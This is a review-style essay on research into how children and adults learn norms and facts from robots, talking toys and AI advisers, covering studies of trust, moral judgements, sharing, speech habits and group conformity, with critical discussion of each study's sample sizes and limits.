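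In studies where children choose between learning from a person and a robot, accuracy matters more than being human. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a person and a robot naming objects. Children preferred whichever had been accurate, and when both had been accurate, they leaned towards the robot. The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* describes a Concordia University study in which three-year-olds had no preference between a competent Nao robot and an incompetent woman, while five-year-olds preferred the robot even though they knew it was mechanical. Hoehl and colleagues add that five-year-olds also preferred a reliable robot that did not look human.

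Agency may matter more to the youngest children. According to Hoehl and colleagues, Brink and Wellman (2020) found that three-year-olds trusted a robot more when it appeared to have agency. This would fit with a meta-analysis of trust in human speakers, also cited by Hoehl and colleagues, in which four- to six-year-olds consistently put accuracy ahead of a speaker's social characteristics but younger children did not. Three-year-olds who are not yet very good at tracking how often a robot is right might rely more on whether it seems to know what it is doing. However, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi say that the evidence that perceived minds affect children's trust in robots is mixed, whereas the preference for accurate sources does carry over from people to robots.

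Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, measured how children's trust changed during a live game. They had 94 Italian children, aged three, five, seven or nine, guess which of two boxes hid a doll. Each child played with a person on one day and with the robot Nao on another, and the partner always guessed first. The researchers made the partner's guesses right at first, then wrong, then right again. They counted how many rounds each child took to start following the partner, to stop, and to start again.

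Children trusted the person and the robot about equally in all three phases. Yet before the game they had credited the robot with less of a mind, especially less ability to perceive and know things. If trust depended closely on how much of a mind children saw in their partner, they should have trusted the person more.

After the researchers adjusted for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes, three-year-olds trusted the person more and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more. This pattern is weak evidence. It did not appear in the original analysis, and nearly all of the seven- and nine-year-olds passed the simpler theory-of-mind tests, so there was hardly anything to adjust for at those ages.

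The game is also a limited test of learning because the partner could not see the doll either, so a child who understood this had no good reason to follow the partner's guess. Children with a better theory of mind did follow both partners less. Children who trust a person and a robot equally when both are guessing may not do so when the partners claim to know the rules.

### Robots with a mind, a heart or a body

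All of these comparisons have the same weakness. A robot and a person differ in many ways, and so do two robots that behave differently. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi avoided this with their thinking, feeling and hungry robots, which differed only in colour and description. They also described a fourth robot as having no mental capacities. Their three studies included 287 children in total.

In the first two studies, children rated how much they would like to learn from each robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The second study repeated the first with clearer descriptions. Children were told both what each robot could do and what it could not, and were checked for understanding. The average ratings were as follows.

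| Robot | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks, remembers and makes choices | 2.25 | 2.02 |
| Feels love, happiness and sadness, and knows what is nice and what is mean | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| Gets hungry, tired and sick | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Has none of these capacities | 1.27 | 0.99 |

Children were keener to learn from a robot they believed had any sort of mind than from one they believed had none. In the second study, the advantage over the mindless robot ranged from a *d* of 0.53 for the hungry robot to 0.86 for the thinking one, a medium to large effect. This is some of the clearest evidence that children's beliefs about a robot's mind, rather than its looks or behaviour, can change how they regard it as a teacher.

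It is strange, though, that children saw a robot as a better teacher if it could get hungry. They also rated the hungry robot as smarter than the mindless one, even though the researchers had told them that the hungry robot could not understand things. Younger children may have given higher ratings to any robot that resembled them. In the first study, the hungry robot's advantage was gone by age nine and the feeling robot's by nine and a half. The description of the mindless robot may also have put children off, since it began by saying that the robot "cannot do any of the things that you can do". Children who took this literally would doubt that the robot could teach, whatever they thought about minds.

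The third study had 96 new children choose between robots, to test which ones they would learn from rather than which ones they wanted to learn from. Half of the children heard two robots give different names for an unfamiliar object, such as "modi" and "toma", and said which name they thought was right. A preference for the thinking robot over the feeling one appeared at seven and a half and grew with age. From that age, children chose the name the thinking robot gave more than 63% of the time. The feeling robot's niceness seems to have had little influence on which name they chose.

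The other half heard about a donation box for children who had no toys, stickers or cookies. Two robots had given different amounts, and each child said which robot's amount they would match. At every age, children chose between the thinking robot and the feeling one at chance. This is surprising, since the researchers had described the feeling robot as knowing what is nice and what is mean. Children did not prefer it to the hungry robot either. Danovitch and Keil had earlier found that children preferred moral advisers who were good with emotions to intelligent ones.

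The result is only weak evidence against the idea that moral understanding makes a robot influential, because the task gave children so little information that they could reasonably have picked at random. They chose which robot to copy without learning how much either had given. They also gave nothing away themselves, but only imagined having the same things as the robots. No robot said that anyone ought to share.

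The third study also left out the mindless robot, so it can't show whether having a mind makes a robot's generosity more worth imitating. It used the same descriptions as the first study, which left children free to assume that the feeling robot could also think. From about eight and a half, children did prefer the thinking robot to the hungry one when the two tasks were combined. This suggests that thinking matters for social learning too, but most of what these studies establish is about words.

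### Introducing a robot as a friend or as a machine

How a robot is described may matter less once it starts to move and talk. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 22 children aged three to seven play with Tega, a fluffy robot that a hidden operator controlled. For some children, an experimenter introduced Tega as a friend and addressed the child and robot together ("You two are going to play a game together"). For the others, she introduced it as a robot ("You are going to play a game with it").

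Introducing the robot as a "friend" or as a "machine" made no difference to what children said about it. Of the children, 74% said that it could think, and every child who answered said that it could be happy. The "machine" group looked at the robot more while child and robot viewed funny pictures together, but the "friend" group looked at it more during one turn of a sorting game. More than half of the parents in the "friend" group, and none in the "machine" group, remarked that their child was less shy or more talkative than usual. However, the recordings showed no reliable difference in how much the children spoke.

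The researchers did not measure learning, so these results provide almost no evidence about it. The closest they came was a plan to count how often children mimicked Tega's expressions, described in an earlier report by Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues, *A Study to Measure the Effect of Framing a Robot*. The later paper gives no results for this. With about 11 children in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of roughly 1.2 standard deviations or more. The two differences in gaze also point in opposite directions.

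Still, the introduction did not change what children believed, perhaps because a child who has just heard a furry robot ask about her favourite colour does not care that an adult called it "it". The threshold model would predict this for a robot that behaves realistically enough. By contrast, children who saw the still pictures that Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi used had only the description to go on.

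Words from the robot itself may work better, at least with older children. In a study by van Straten and colleagues, cited by Hoehl and colleagues, a robot told eight- to ten-year-olds that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. The children then trusted it less and felt less close to it, apparently because they saw it as less human. But the researchers measured feelings of trust, and a child can feel less close to a robot and still do as it says.

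### What children think robots can think and feel

If perceived agency affects learning, its influence should change as children grow up, because their ideas about robots change. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) asked 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 adults about a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. Participants rated agency and experience from 0 to 3.

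| | Agency, children | Agency, adults | Experience, children | Experience, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 2.26 | 2.49 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Robot | 2.19 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| Toy bear | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Children thought the robot had nearly as much agency as the boy. Adults still thought it had a good deal of agency, but hardly more ability to feel than a toy bear. So any influence that depends on a robot seeming to have feelings, such as not wanting to disappoint it, should fade with age, while influence that depends on it seeming to think could last into adulthood.

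Hoehl and colleagues describe a general trend in which older children see machines less as social beings but rely on them more for information. In one study, four-year-olds mainly took their questions to a person, while five-year-olds and adults preferred a search engine. In another, seven- and eight-year-olds were more inclined than younger children to ask a voice assistant about facts, but children kept more of their personal questions for people as they got older. Susceptibility to social pressure from robots may decrease with age, since children in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment gave in to a group of robots that adults resisted.

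This trend counts against the idea that the more mind children see in a machine, the more they believe it. But it isn't conclusive, because older children have also spent more time with search engines and learned that their answers are usually right. A better test would vary how much agency children of the same age see in the same robot.

Lopez-Mobilia (2015), in *Children’s Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot*, varied whether a robot seemed to act on its own without changing its looks or telling children what it could think. Five- and seven-year-olds watched a Nao robot called Robbie knock down a tower of blocks that another child had supposedly built. In one group, an adult seemed to control Robbie with a device attached to it by a cable. In the other, Robbie seemed to move by itself, and children credited it with more of a mind. The children then judged how much Robbie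 was to blame, but they were not asked whether they would do as it did. The same method could be used to test whether children are more likely to adopt a rule from a robot that seems to act on its own.

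## Children's judgements of right and wrong, sharing and manners

A child can copy a robot's way of opening a box without changing her mind about how people ought to behave. Some researchers have therefore studied norms directly by asking children what is OK or watching whether they share. Most of these studies are small, and few varied how much of a mind the machine seemed to have.

### A doll that says teasing is OK

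The question about teasing comes from an experiment by Williams and colleagues with 40 children aged 4 to 10. The researchers used My Friend Cayla, a toy on sale at the time that looks and sounds like a toddler. Cayla can't move or see, and a hidden researcher used a phone app to send it the words it spoke.

Each child first watched five short videos alone on a tablet, each asking whether something was "OK or not OK". Two questions were about moral rules (teasing and hitting) and three were about conventional rules (taking out a toy at snack time, standing up during story time and wearing a costume to daycare). Then 12 of the children played tic-tac-toe with the doll, and another 14 played with an adult whom the researchers had told to be silly and to lose at least half the games. Both groups then answered the five questions again, but this time their partner said each behaviour was OK before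 the child chose an answer. The partner didn't argue with children who disagreed. The remaining 14 children, the control group, answered twice without a partner.

The researchers counted how often children switched from "not OK" to "OK". Across all three groups, children switched on 31% of the conventional questions and 15% of the moral ones, which fits earlier work by Kim and colleagues on preschoolers under peer pressure. Compared with the control group, children who had heard the adult changed significantly more of their conventional answers but not significantly more of their moral ones. Surprisingly, children who had heard the doll showed the opposite pattern.

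An effect can reach statistical significance with one partner and miss it with the other even if the doll and the adult are equally persuasive. Williams and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between the two, but their test statistics allow a rough one. The table shows how often a randomly chosen child from a partner's group would have changed more answers than a randomly chosen child from the control group, counting a tie as half. A partner with no influence would score 50%.

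| Partner | Moral questions | Conventional questions |
|---|---|---|
| Doll | 75% | 67% |
| Adult | 64% | about 80% |

With so few children, each of these figures could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low, so the doll and the adult may not have differed at all.

The doll's effect on moral answers is also weak evidence when taken alone. At least half of the children with the doll changed neither of their moral answers. The *p*-value was 0.033, so a difference this large would turn up about 3% of the time if the doll had no effect. However, the researchers ran six such tests, and when there are no real effects, six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05. The groups also differed in age, from an average of 6.2 years in the control group to 7.0 in the adult's group. The experiment gives some evidence that the doll swayed children, but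 very little that it swayed them on moral questions in particular.

Children also gave their second answers with the doll or the adult beside them, so some of those who switched may have complied without changing their minds.

### The forbidden box

Of the 40 children, 31 went on to a harder test. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat in it, asked the child to wait without looking inside, and left the room for five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look, starting with a remark that there was a surprise in the box and ending with a direct instruction to open it.

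Six of the 12 children with the adult opened the box, compared with two of the 19 who were with the doll or alone. Children with the doll waited an average of 4 minutes 58 seconds, slightly longer than children who were alone. The adult was clearly more persuasive than the doll, but only eight children took this test with the doll, too few to show that a doll can't persuade a child to disobey. Even if a quarter of all children would open the box at a doll's urging, more than a third of samples of eight would include at most one such child.

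Some children told the doll off. One boy said, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," moved the box out of its reach and reminded it what the researcher had told them. He saw the doll as something that ought to follow rules, but that didn't lead him to believe what it said the rules were.

### Were the children testing the doll?

Williams and colleagues suggest that some children agreed with Cayla on moral questions just to see what it would do. They describe a child who stared at the doll when it approved of teasing, but answered "not OK". On the next question, the child looked at the doll again, then agreed with it on that question and the next two. But the test had only one moral question besides the one about teasing, so at least two of those three answers were about conventions. The example therefore doesn't explain why the doll would have had more effect on moral answers.

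The researchers suggest that, on the conventional questions and the box, children thought Cayla didn't know the rules and treated it like a younger child who needed teaching. This fits the idea that conventions belong to a group and that an outsider can't speak for it. But if children thought the doll didn't even know that people sit down for story time, they had little reason to trust it about hitting either. The whole pattern would make sense only if children dismissed the doll on conventions but played along with it on moral rules. A simpler explanation is that the groups were too small to reveal a pattern.

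The adult is also an awkward comparison because the two partners differed in apparent age and authority, and in whether they could see and move, as well as in whether they were human. Adults run daycares, so when an adult says that it is OK to take out a toy at snack time, a child may reasonably hear this as permission, though no adult can make hitting OK by saying so. Williams and colleagues would have preferred a child as the human partner but thought it unethical to train one for the role, and they acknowledge that this weakens the study.

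The researchers measured children's perceptions of the doll but did not vary them experimentally. After the tests, children in the doll's group rated its intelligence, truthfulness and lifelikeness on seven-point scales. The ratings varied widely. Of the ten children who rated lifelikeness, four chose the end of the scale marked "like a person" and two the end marked "like a doll". None of the ratings correlated with how much children conformed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that perceived agency matters, because with 11 children only a large correlation, of about 0.6 or more, would be statistically significant. Young children's ratings may also be unreliable. For example, one boy rejected everything the doll said and scolded it repeatedly, then reported that it always told the truth.

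### Robots that give away stickers

Children can also learn what is normal by watching what a robot does. In *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (Peter, Kühne and Barco, 2021), 61 children aged 8 to 10 took turns with a robot in four rounds of a game against a computer. After each round, the child and the robot could give away stickers. The robot gave generously in front of some children and gave little in front of others.

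Children who had played with the generous robot gave away more stickers and thought that more children share. The second effect is a change in a descriptive norm, and it is slightly odd because what a robot gives away isn't obviously evidence about children. Perhaps playing on the same side against a computer made the robot seem like one of them. Or children who had just given a lot may have assumed that others would do the same.

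The generous robot made children more likely to give something in the first of the four rounds, but not in later ones. Its effect on how much they gave was clearest in the last round, so brief politeness towards the robot probably doesn't explain it.

CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, says the CHILDROBOT project showed that robots can increase children's prosocial behaviour by acting as role models. Comparing a generous robot with a less generous one can't establish this without a group that saw no example, because the less generous robot may have made children less generous.

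Peter and colleagues varied only the robot's generosity, whereas Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi varied its apparent mind. Every child in the study by Peter and colleagues had a robot to follow, so the study cannot rule out that a card showing how many stickers the previous player had given would have had the same effect.

### When a robot is watching

Perceived agency did make a difference in an experiment where the robot only watched. *The effect of a social robot on the sharing behavior* (Li, Liu and Pang, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 162 children in China met a robot and could then share stickers anonymously. A person watched some of the children, the robot watched others, and the rest had no observer. The table shows the average number of stickers they shared.

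| Age | Person watching | Robot watching | Nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3.11 | 3.59 | 1.59 |
| Five | 3.93 | 3.11 | 3.30 |

Three-year-olds shared two more stickers in front of the robot than when nobody was watching (*d* of about 0.9). The robot affected them at least as much as the person did. Five-year-olds shared about as much in front of the robot as with no observer.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 192 three-year-olds and varied whether the robot seemed to have a mind. One group met a robot that seemed to think, make decisions, know things and respond to others. Another met a robot without these abilities, and the third went straight to the sharing game. Children shared more in front of the robot that seemed to think than children in the other two groups did.

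That is the most direct evidence here that a machine's perceived agency can change how children behave where a norm applies. But the robot didn't teach the children anything, since it neither shared nor said that anyone should. Children who give more in front of an observer presumably already know that people approve of sharing. The robot's presence gave them a reason to act on that knowledge, which is normative influence, and they may have gone back to keeping their stickers as soon as it was gone.

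It is also uncertain which belief about the robot mattered. The average rating of its psychological abilities rose from 0.84 to 1.16 when it seemed to think, but the rating of whether it was alive rose much more, from 0.40 to 1.16. Children may also want to please a robot that responds to them because it is better company. The difference between the age groups in the first experiment adds to the uncertainty. Li and colleagues found that five-year-olds credited the robot with about as many psychological abilities as three-year-olds did, though they were more aware that it was artificial. If believing that a robot can think were enough to make children care about its opinion, the five-year-olds should have cared too.

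However, five-year-olds may not be indifferent to robots in general. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Okumura and colleagues whose title reports that children this age care about their reputation after interacting with a social robot.

### Does talking to a machine change how children talk to people?

Parents worry that children who bark orders at a voice assistant will start talking to people the same way. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether children who pick up a way of speaking from an agent also use it with people. They invented the way of speaking so that children wouldn't already have learned it elsewhere.

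The researchers had 22 children aged five to ten chat with an animated character on a tablet. A hidden researcher supplied the character's words. The character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. It then periodically slowed to about a fifth of its normal speed. Fourteen children used the word the first time this happened, and the other eight needed one to three reminders.

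Each child then talked to another animated character, a parent and a researcher, in that order. All three slowed their speech without explaining why or mentioning the word "bungo". Parents did the same at home, usually within a day. The table shows how many children said "bungo".

| Whom the child was talking to | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Another character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
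| Researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Children took a habit of speech from a machine and used it with people. But 11 of the 13 who said "bungo" to a parent in the laboratory said it playfully, though they had said it matter-of-factly to the characters. One girl smiled and said, "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying the word on her mother. Several parents later described it as an inside joke. The joke depends on knowing that people don't normally speak to each other this way, so these children had probably learned a rule for talking to machines and enjoyed applying it to people.

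The researcher had been in the room while children learned and practised the word, so they could expect her to know about it too. Most children still waited politely while she dragged out her questions, though some smirked or glanced at their parents. Hiniker and colleagues think that children were applying the usual rules for talking to strangers. They add that some children may not have realised that the word applied. Since the researcher's turn always came after the parent's, some children may also have lost interest in the game.

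The experiment neither varied nor measured perceived agency, and it had no comparison group that learned the word from a person or a card. The word was also useful, at least with the characters, so children had a reason to use it no matter who taught it. A rude tone could spread differently, without a lesson or a joke. In a University of Washington summary (2021), Hiniker says that talking to such agents might still subtly influence the language or tone children use with other people.

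Research on politeness to voice assistants mostly examines how children address the devices. Hiniker and colleagues cite Garg and Sengupta, who observed children greeting a smart speaker with questions such as "How are you, Google?" and called for a "politeness mode" in response to parents' concerns. Neither the greetings nor the concerns show that children carry manners over from devices to people. Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced the robot Tega to children as either a friend or a machine and recorded courteous and helpful acts during a game. They found only subtle differences in children's social behaviour between the two introductions.

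### Toys that hold a conversation

Cayla could say only what its makers or an operator had prepared. Newer toys use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can respond to almost anything a child says. They can therefore convey norms in many more situations, including through their responses when a child is unkind.

Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three talking toys, Grem, Grok and Gabbo. At first, the children often spoke to the toys as they would to a person, saying "please" or asking permission to ask a question. When the toys didn't listen, the children became blunter. One boy asked politely for a different song, then said "stop" several times and finally ordered the toy to go to sleep.

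Some children then called the toys "ugly" or "dumb" and joked about throwing them into the ocean. The toys remained friendly and often apologised. When one boy said he was smarter than his toy, it agreed that he was really smart, and he kept teasing it. Dangol and colleagues worry that children may conclude that any way of treating others is acceptable, because the toys did not object or walk off as a playmate would have.

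Children would then be learning an injunctive norm from what a machine fails to do. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how the children treated anyone else afterwards, or compare the toys with ordinary dolls, which also never object. They recorded how children made sense of the toys but did not vary how much of a mind the toys seemed to have. Perceived agency could work in either direction. A child who sees the toy as a playmate may take its good humour as a sign that teasing is harmless, whereas one who thinks it is fake, as the teasing boy said, has no reason to draw conclusions about people from its reaction.

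Toys could also convey norms about feelings. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes sessions in which 14 young children played with Gabbo. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot and suggested keeping the fun going. The researchers note that this may have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant. When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines. Researchers would need to observe children repeatedly to find out whether those who get such replies start keeping their feelings to themselves.

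Children also bring their own norms to these toys. Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, had 76 children aged 7 to 9 design talking versions of their favourite toys in a summer-school workshop. The children decided each toy's character and behaviour, and a language model then played the part. Of the 71 designs the researchers could classify, 58% included rules about civility, such as not swearing or bullying, and 38% included rules against hurting people. Some children wanted their toys to tell the truth or not to cheat. The children asked for much the same rules whether the toy was a teddy bear or a truck.

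These figures may overstate the children's concern with manners, because the workshop asked them to set limits on their toys' behaviour and they did so in front of a teacher. Xiao and colleagues studied how children design and test toys, not what they learn from them, and did not vary the toys' perceived agency. About three in five of the children's messages tested the toy, most often by asking who it was or what it knew. This makes it more plausible that some of the children with Cayla were testing the doll, although the workshop taught children to look for an AI's mistakes. When a toy didn't behave as they expected, the children in the workshop usually corrected it or tried again, much as the boy with the box had corrected Cayla.

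## Group pressure from robots and AI advisers

The children who heard a doll approve of teasing faced one machine at a time. People often learn norms from several others at once, and a united group can exert both informational and normative influence. Researchers have tested whether groups of robots and panels of chatbots also influence people in these ways, but mostly with questions of fact.

### Asch's lines

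In Solomon Asch's original experiments in the 1950s, college students said which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after actors posing as fellow students had answered aloud. On 12 of the 18 trials, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Vollmer and colleagues report that students answered wrongly on 32% of those 12 trials, though a quarter of the students never went along with the actors.

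The task is useful because it is easy. A student who can see that the second line matches but says "the third" has learned almost nothing about the lines from the actors and is probably trying not to stand out, which is normative influence. Most of this conformity disappears when people answer in private, as it did in the experiment that Sowden and colleagues describe. When researchers make the lines more alike, people follow the group more, partly through informational influence, because they have reason to doubt their own eyes.

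### Three people or three robots

Vollmer and colleagues replaced the actors with three small Nao robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop. The robots blinked, spoke in different voices and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. The experimenter made eye contact with the robots as if they were taking part too.

Of the 60 adults in the first experiment, 20 answered alone, 20 sat with three human actors and 20 sat with the robots. The human actors cut the odds of a correct answer on the critical trials by about four fifths. The robots had no detectable effect, though a reduction of about a third remains statistically possible, which would still be far smaller than the human actors' effect.

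In the second experiment, 43 children aged seven to nine did the task at their school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. Children with the robots made more mistakes on the critical trials but not on the trials where the robots answered correctly, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. However, the analysis appears to treat each child's 12 critical answers as independent, so a few very compliant children could make the effect look more certain than it is.

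People often misreport one number from this experiment. When children with the robots got a critical trial wrong, 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer. That is a share of the wrong answers, not of the children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 children each get 10 of the 12 critical trials right. They give 40 wrong answers, and if 30 of those match the robots, the figure is 75%, although the children went along with the robots on only 30 of 240 trials, or 12.5%. Some matches will also be accidental, since each trial has only two wrong answers. Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* gives the 74% correctly but also says that when the robots were wrong, "the kids would too", which suggests that children nearly always followed them. A similar number from Asch's work, which does count people, may add to the confusion. *Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van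 der Putten and Lamers, 2021) notes that 75% of his participants conformed at least once.

Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with other children, because seven-year-olds are hard to train to act convincingly as a group. So the experiment can't show whether the robots swayed children more or less than classmates would have. The researchers also did not measure how anyone perceived the robots. Reinecke and colleagues found that children attribute more agency, and much more feeling, to a robot than adults do, which could explain why only the children gave in. But children are also more easily influenced by people. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may also have thought the adult who brought the robots into school expected the robots to be right. The children also answered aloud in front of the robots, so they may have complied without believing what they said.

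### One robot among people

Robots may have more influence when they join a group of people than when they make up the whole group. In *Adults still can't resist* (2022), Qin, Chen and colleagues placed one robot among the people giving answers in Asch's task and found that it added to the pressure on adults. They also had the robot disagree with the rest of the group. Participants then conformed less, whether the robot gave the correct answer or a different wrong one, but they were more accurate only when it gave the correct answer. A human dissenter who answered correctly helped somewhat more than the robot did.

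In the last result, the robot gave a wrong answer that differed from the group's. This didn't help participants judge the line, but it broke the group's agreement, which was enough to make them less willing to go along. This suggests that participants counted the robot as a member of the group, at least when deciding whether they would be alone in disagreeing. Perhaps the robot gained that status from the people around it, as theories based on group membership would predict. It is unclear whether the robot needed to seem like an agent, since a screen showing the same wrong answer might also have made the group look less united.

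### When there is no obvious answer

Several earlier studies by other teams did not find that adults conform to groups of robots. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) suggest that the tasks in these studies, comparing lines and giving the past tenses of verbs, were too easy. People who are sure of the answer and unsure about the robots have no reason to follow them.

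They therefore gave 30 adults a game without an obvious answer. Each participant played with three snowman-shaped robots, 15 centimetres tall. In each round, the participant was given a word such as "irony" and picked the one of six whimsical pictures that suited it best. Half of the participants then saw how many players had chosen each picture, and all participants could change their answer before hearing which picture was correct. In 6 of the 20 rounds, the robots all chose the same picture, which was reasonable but different from the participant's.

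Participants who could see the robots' choices changed their answer in 29% of these rounds, compared with 6% of those who couldn't. They seem to have changed mainly because they thought the robots might be right. When asked why, 69% mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. In one round, every participant chose the same picture for "control", a hand holding a tornado, and none of them changed it. Participants also tracked the robots' record. If they had followed the robots and been right, they followed them again in 55% of the next such rounds, compared with 29% if they had followed them and been wrong. This is what one would expect if people judge robots as they judge other informants.

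Pressure may have played some part, since participants who could see the robots' choices reported more of it on a rating scale. In a later experiment with 63 people, reported in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues tried to separate informational from normative influence by varying what participants knew. Those who had more information about the robots' answers conformed more, which the researchers attribute to informational influence. Those who knew they were in the minority also conformed more and felt more pressure, which the researchers attribute to normative influence. But learning that three others disagree with you is also information, so the second comparison doesn't isolate pressure.

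Ambiguity can't fully explain the earlier failures, either. Vollmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Brandstetter in which four robots failed to sway adults even when the lines were hard to judge. In the 2018 picture game, the other players' choices appeared on a screen as anonymous red crosses. Participants who didn't see the crosses were still with the robots, so the experiment shows that the crosses mattered but doesn't show that they had to come from robots. The same crosses might have had as much effect if they had been attributed to three earlier players or a computer program.

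### Advisers with faces and names

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether a panel of AI advisers has more influence if it looks and talks more like a group of people. Their 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each judged 50 cases of one of three kinds. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and others whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and a language model explained its reasoning.

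Some participants had three advisers with face photos, human names and a conversational tone. The table shows how often participants with three advisers switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Task | Plain advisers | Humanlike advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Roughly pooling the three tasks gives an increase of about 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −5 to +10 points. So a large effect is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

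In a separate check with 61 people, the faces and names did change how people saw the advisers. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings of whether the AI responded with its own intention rose from 2.68 to 3.83, emotion from 1.71 to 3.20, and personality from 1.39 to 4.07. Ratings of its competence hardly changed. This is what we would expect if people follow advisers they think are competent and pay little attention to whether those advisers have intentions.

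The paper's abstract also says that the humanlike design increased "agency in certain tasks". Here, "agency" means the participants' sense of having made the decision themselves, which rose only in the income task. The separate check found that the design also increased the advisers' apparent agency.

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited the participants with humanlike advisers separately and compared them with participants from their first study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The tasks had right answers and didn't require anyone to decide how people ought to behave, so the study provides only indirect evidence about norms.

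Agreement among the advisers affected switching much more than their faces did. In the income task, people with three plain advisers switched 84% of the time when all three disagreed with them, but 44% of the time when only two did. In the other tasks, with five advisers, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. A lone dissenter also reduced conformity in Asch's groups, but here people also had a good reason to follow unanimous advice, because it was more often correct. Participants reported little pressure, with average ratings mostly between 1 and 1.6 out of 6.

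### Chatbots that all agree

Agreement may work differently when a question has no right answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 adults talk with one, three or five chatbots about whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. Participants knew that the chatbots were AI. The chatbots agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. The arguments were the same regardless of the number of chatbots, so a single chatbot made all the points that three or five would have divided between them.

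Among people whose chatbots disagreed with them, those who talked to three chatbots moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one moved 0.16 points away from it. The arguments were the same in both groups, so this difference of about 0.7 standard deviations is a problem for accounts in which only the content matters. However, people who talked to five chatbots did not move significantly more than those who talked to one.

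More people reported feeling pressure to agree when the group of chatbots was larger: one person with a single chatbot, four with three chatbots and six with five. One participant compared the group to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Participants did not report more informational influence, which is the tendency to treat others' views as evidence, from larger groups. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several chatbots as one system repeating itself, so they feel more pressure when the chatbots agree but don't treat the agreement as further evidence.

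If pressure changed people's minds, though, five chatbots should have changed them at least as much as three did. Song and colleagues propose that five were too many and made people resist. The difference could also be due to chance, because each group had only about 30 people. People in the five-chatbot group were also about seven years younger on average, and younger people in that group felt more pressure, so age may explain some of the extra pressure.

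Tsuchiya and Baba think their results contradict the claim that agreement between AIs adds no evidence, since some participants said they took a majority as a sign of being correct. Both could be true if people count AI votes when predicting someone's income but discount them when deciding what society should allow. But there is little evidence that people discount them in the second case. Going by the order in which Song and colleagues introduce their topics, the three chatbots shifted opinion on video games, a question of fact, but not on self-driving cars, a question of what should be allowed.

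Participants recorded their final opinions in a survey after the conversations, so these shifts are closer to private acceptance than answers given aloud in front of robots are. The study varied the number of chatbots but not how much of a mind each seemed to have, and it had no group of human speakers for comparison.

### Agreeing on what to call a shape

In all of these experiments the group already has a view, and the participant either accepts it or doesn't. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, watched groups create a convention from scratch. Each group had 24 members, a mix of people and AI agents, and the agents were all copies of the same language model. In each of 40 rounds, the members paired up at random and each wrote one sentence describing the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Partners then saw each other's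 sentences and earned more the closer the two were in meaning. Players knew that any partner might be an AI, but not which partners were.

This study comes closer to norm learning than anything else in this section. The figure has no correct description, so the only reason to write "a sitting rabbit" is that other people write it too, much as people drive on the left because everyone else does. Players also had to use wording they learned from one partner with the next, so it had to spread beyond the person or program it came from. But this is a norm only in a weak sense, because nobody had any reason to think that a player who wrote something else had done wrong, and players who copied may just have wanted the money.

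The table shows how similar the descriptions were in the last round, where 1 would mean identical.

| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, while more of them made agreement harder. When agents were a large majority, groups agreed again, but on the agents' kind of wording. Groups with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with many settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in the mostly AI group were also less happy with their group's final description.

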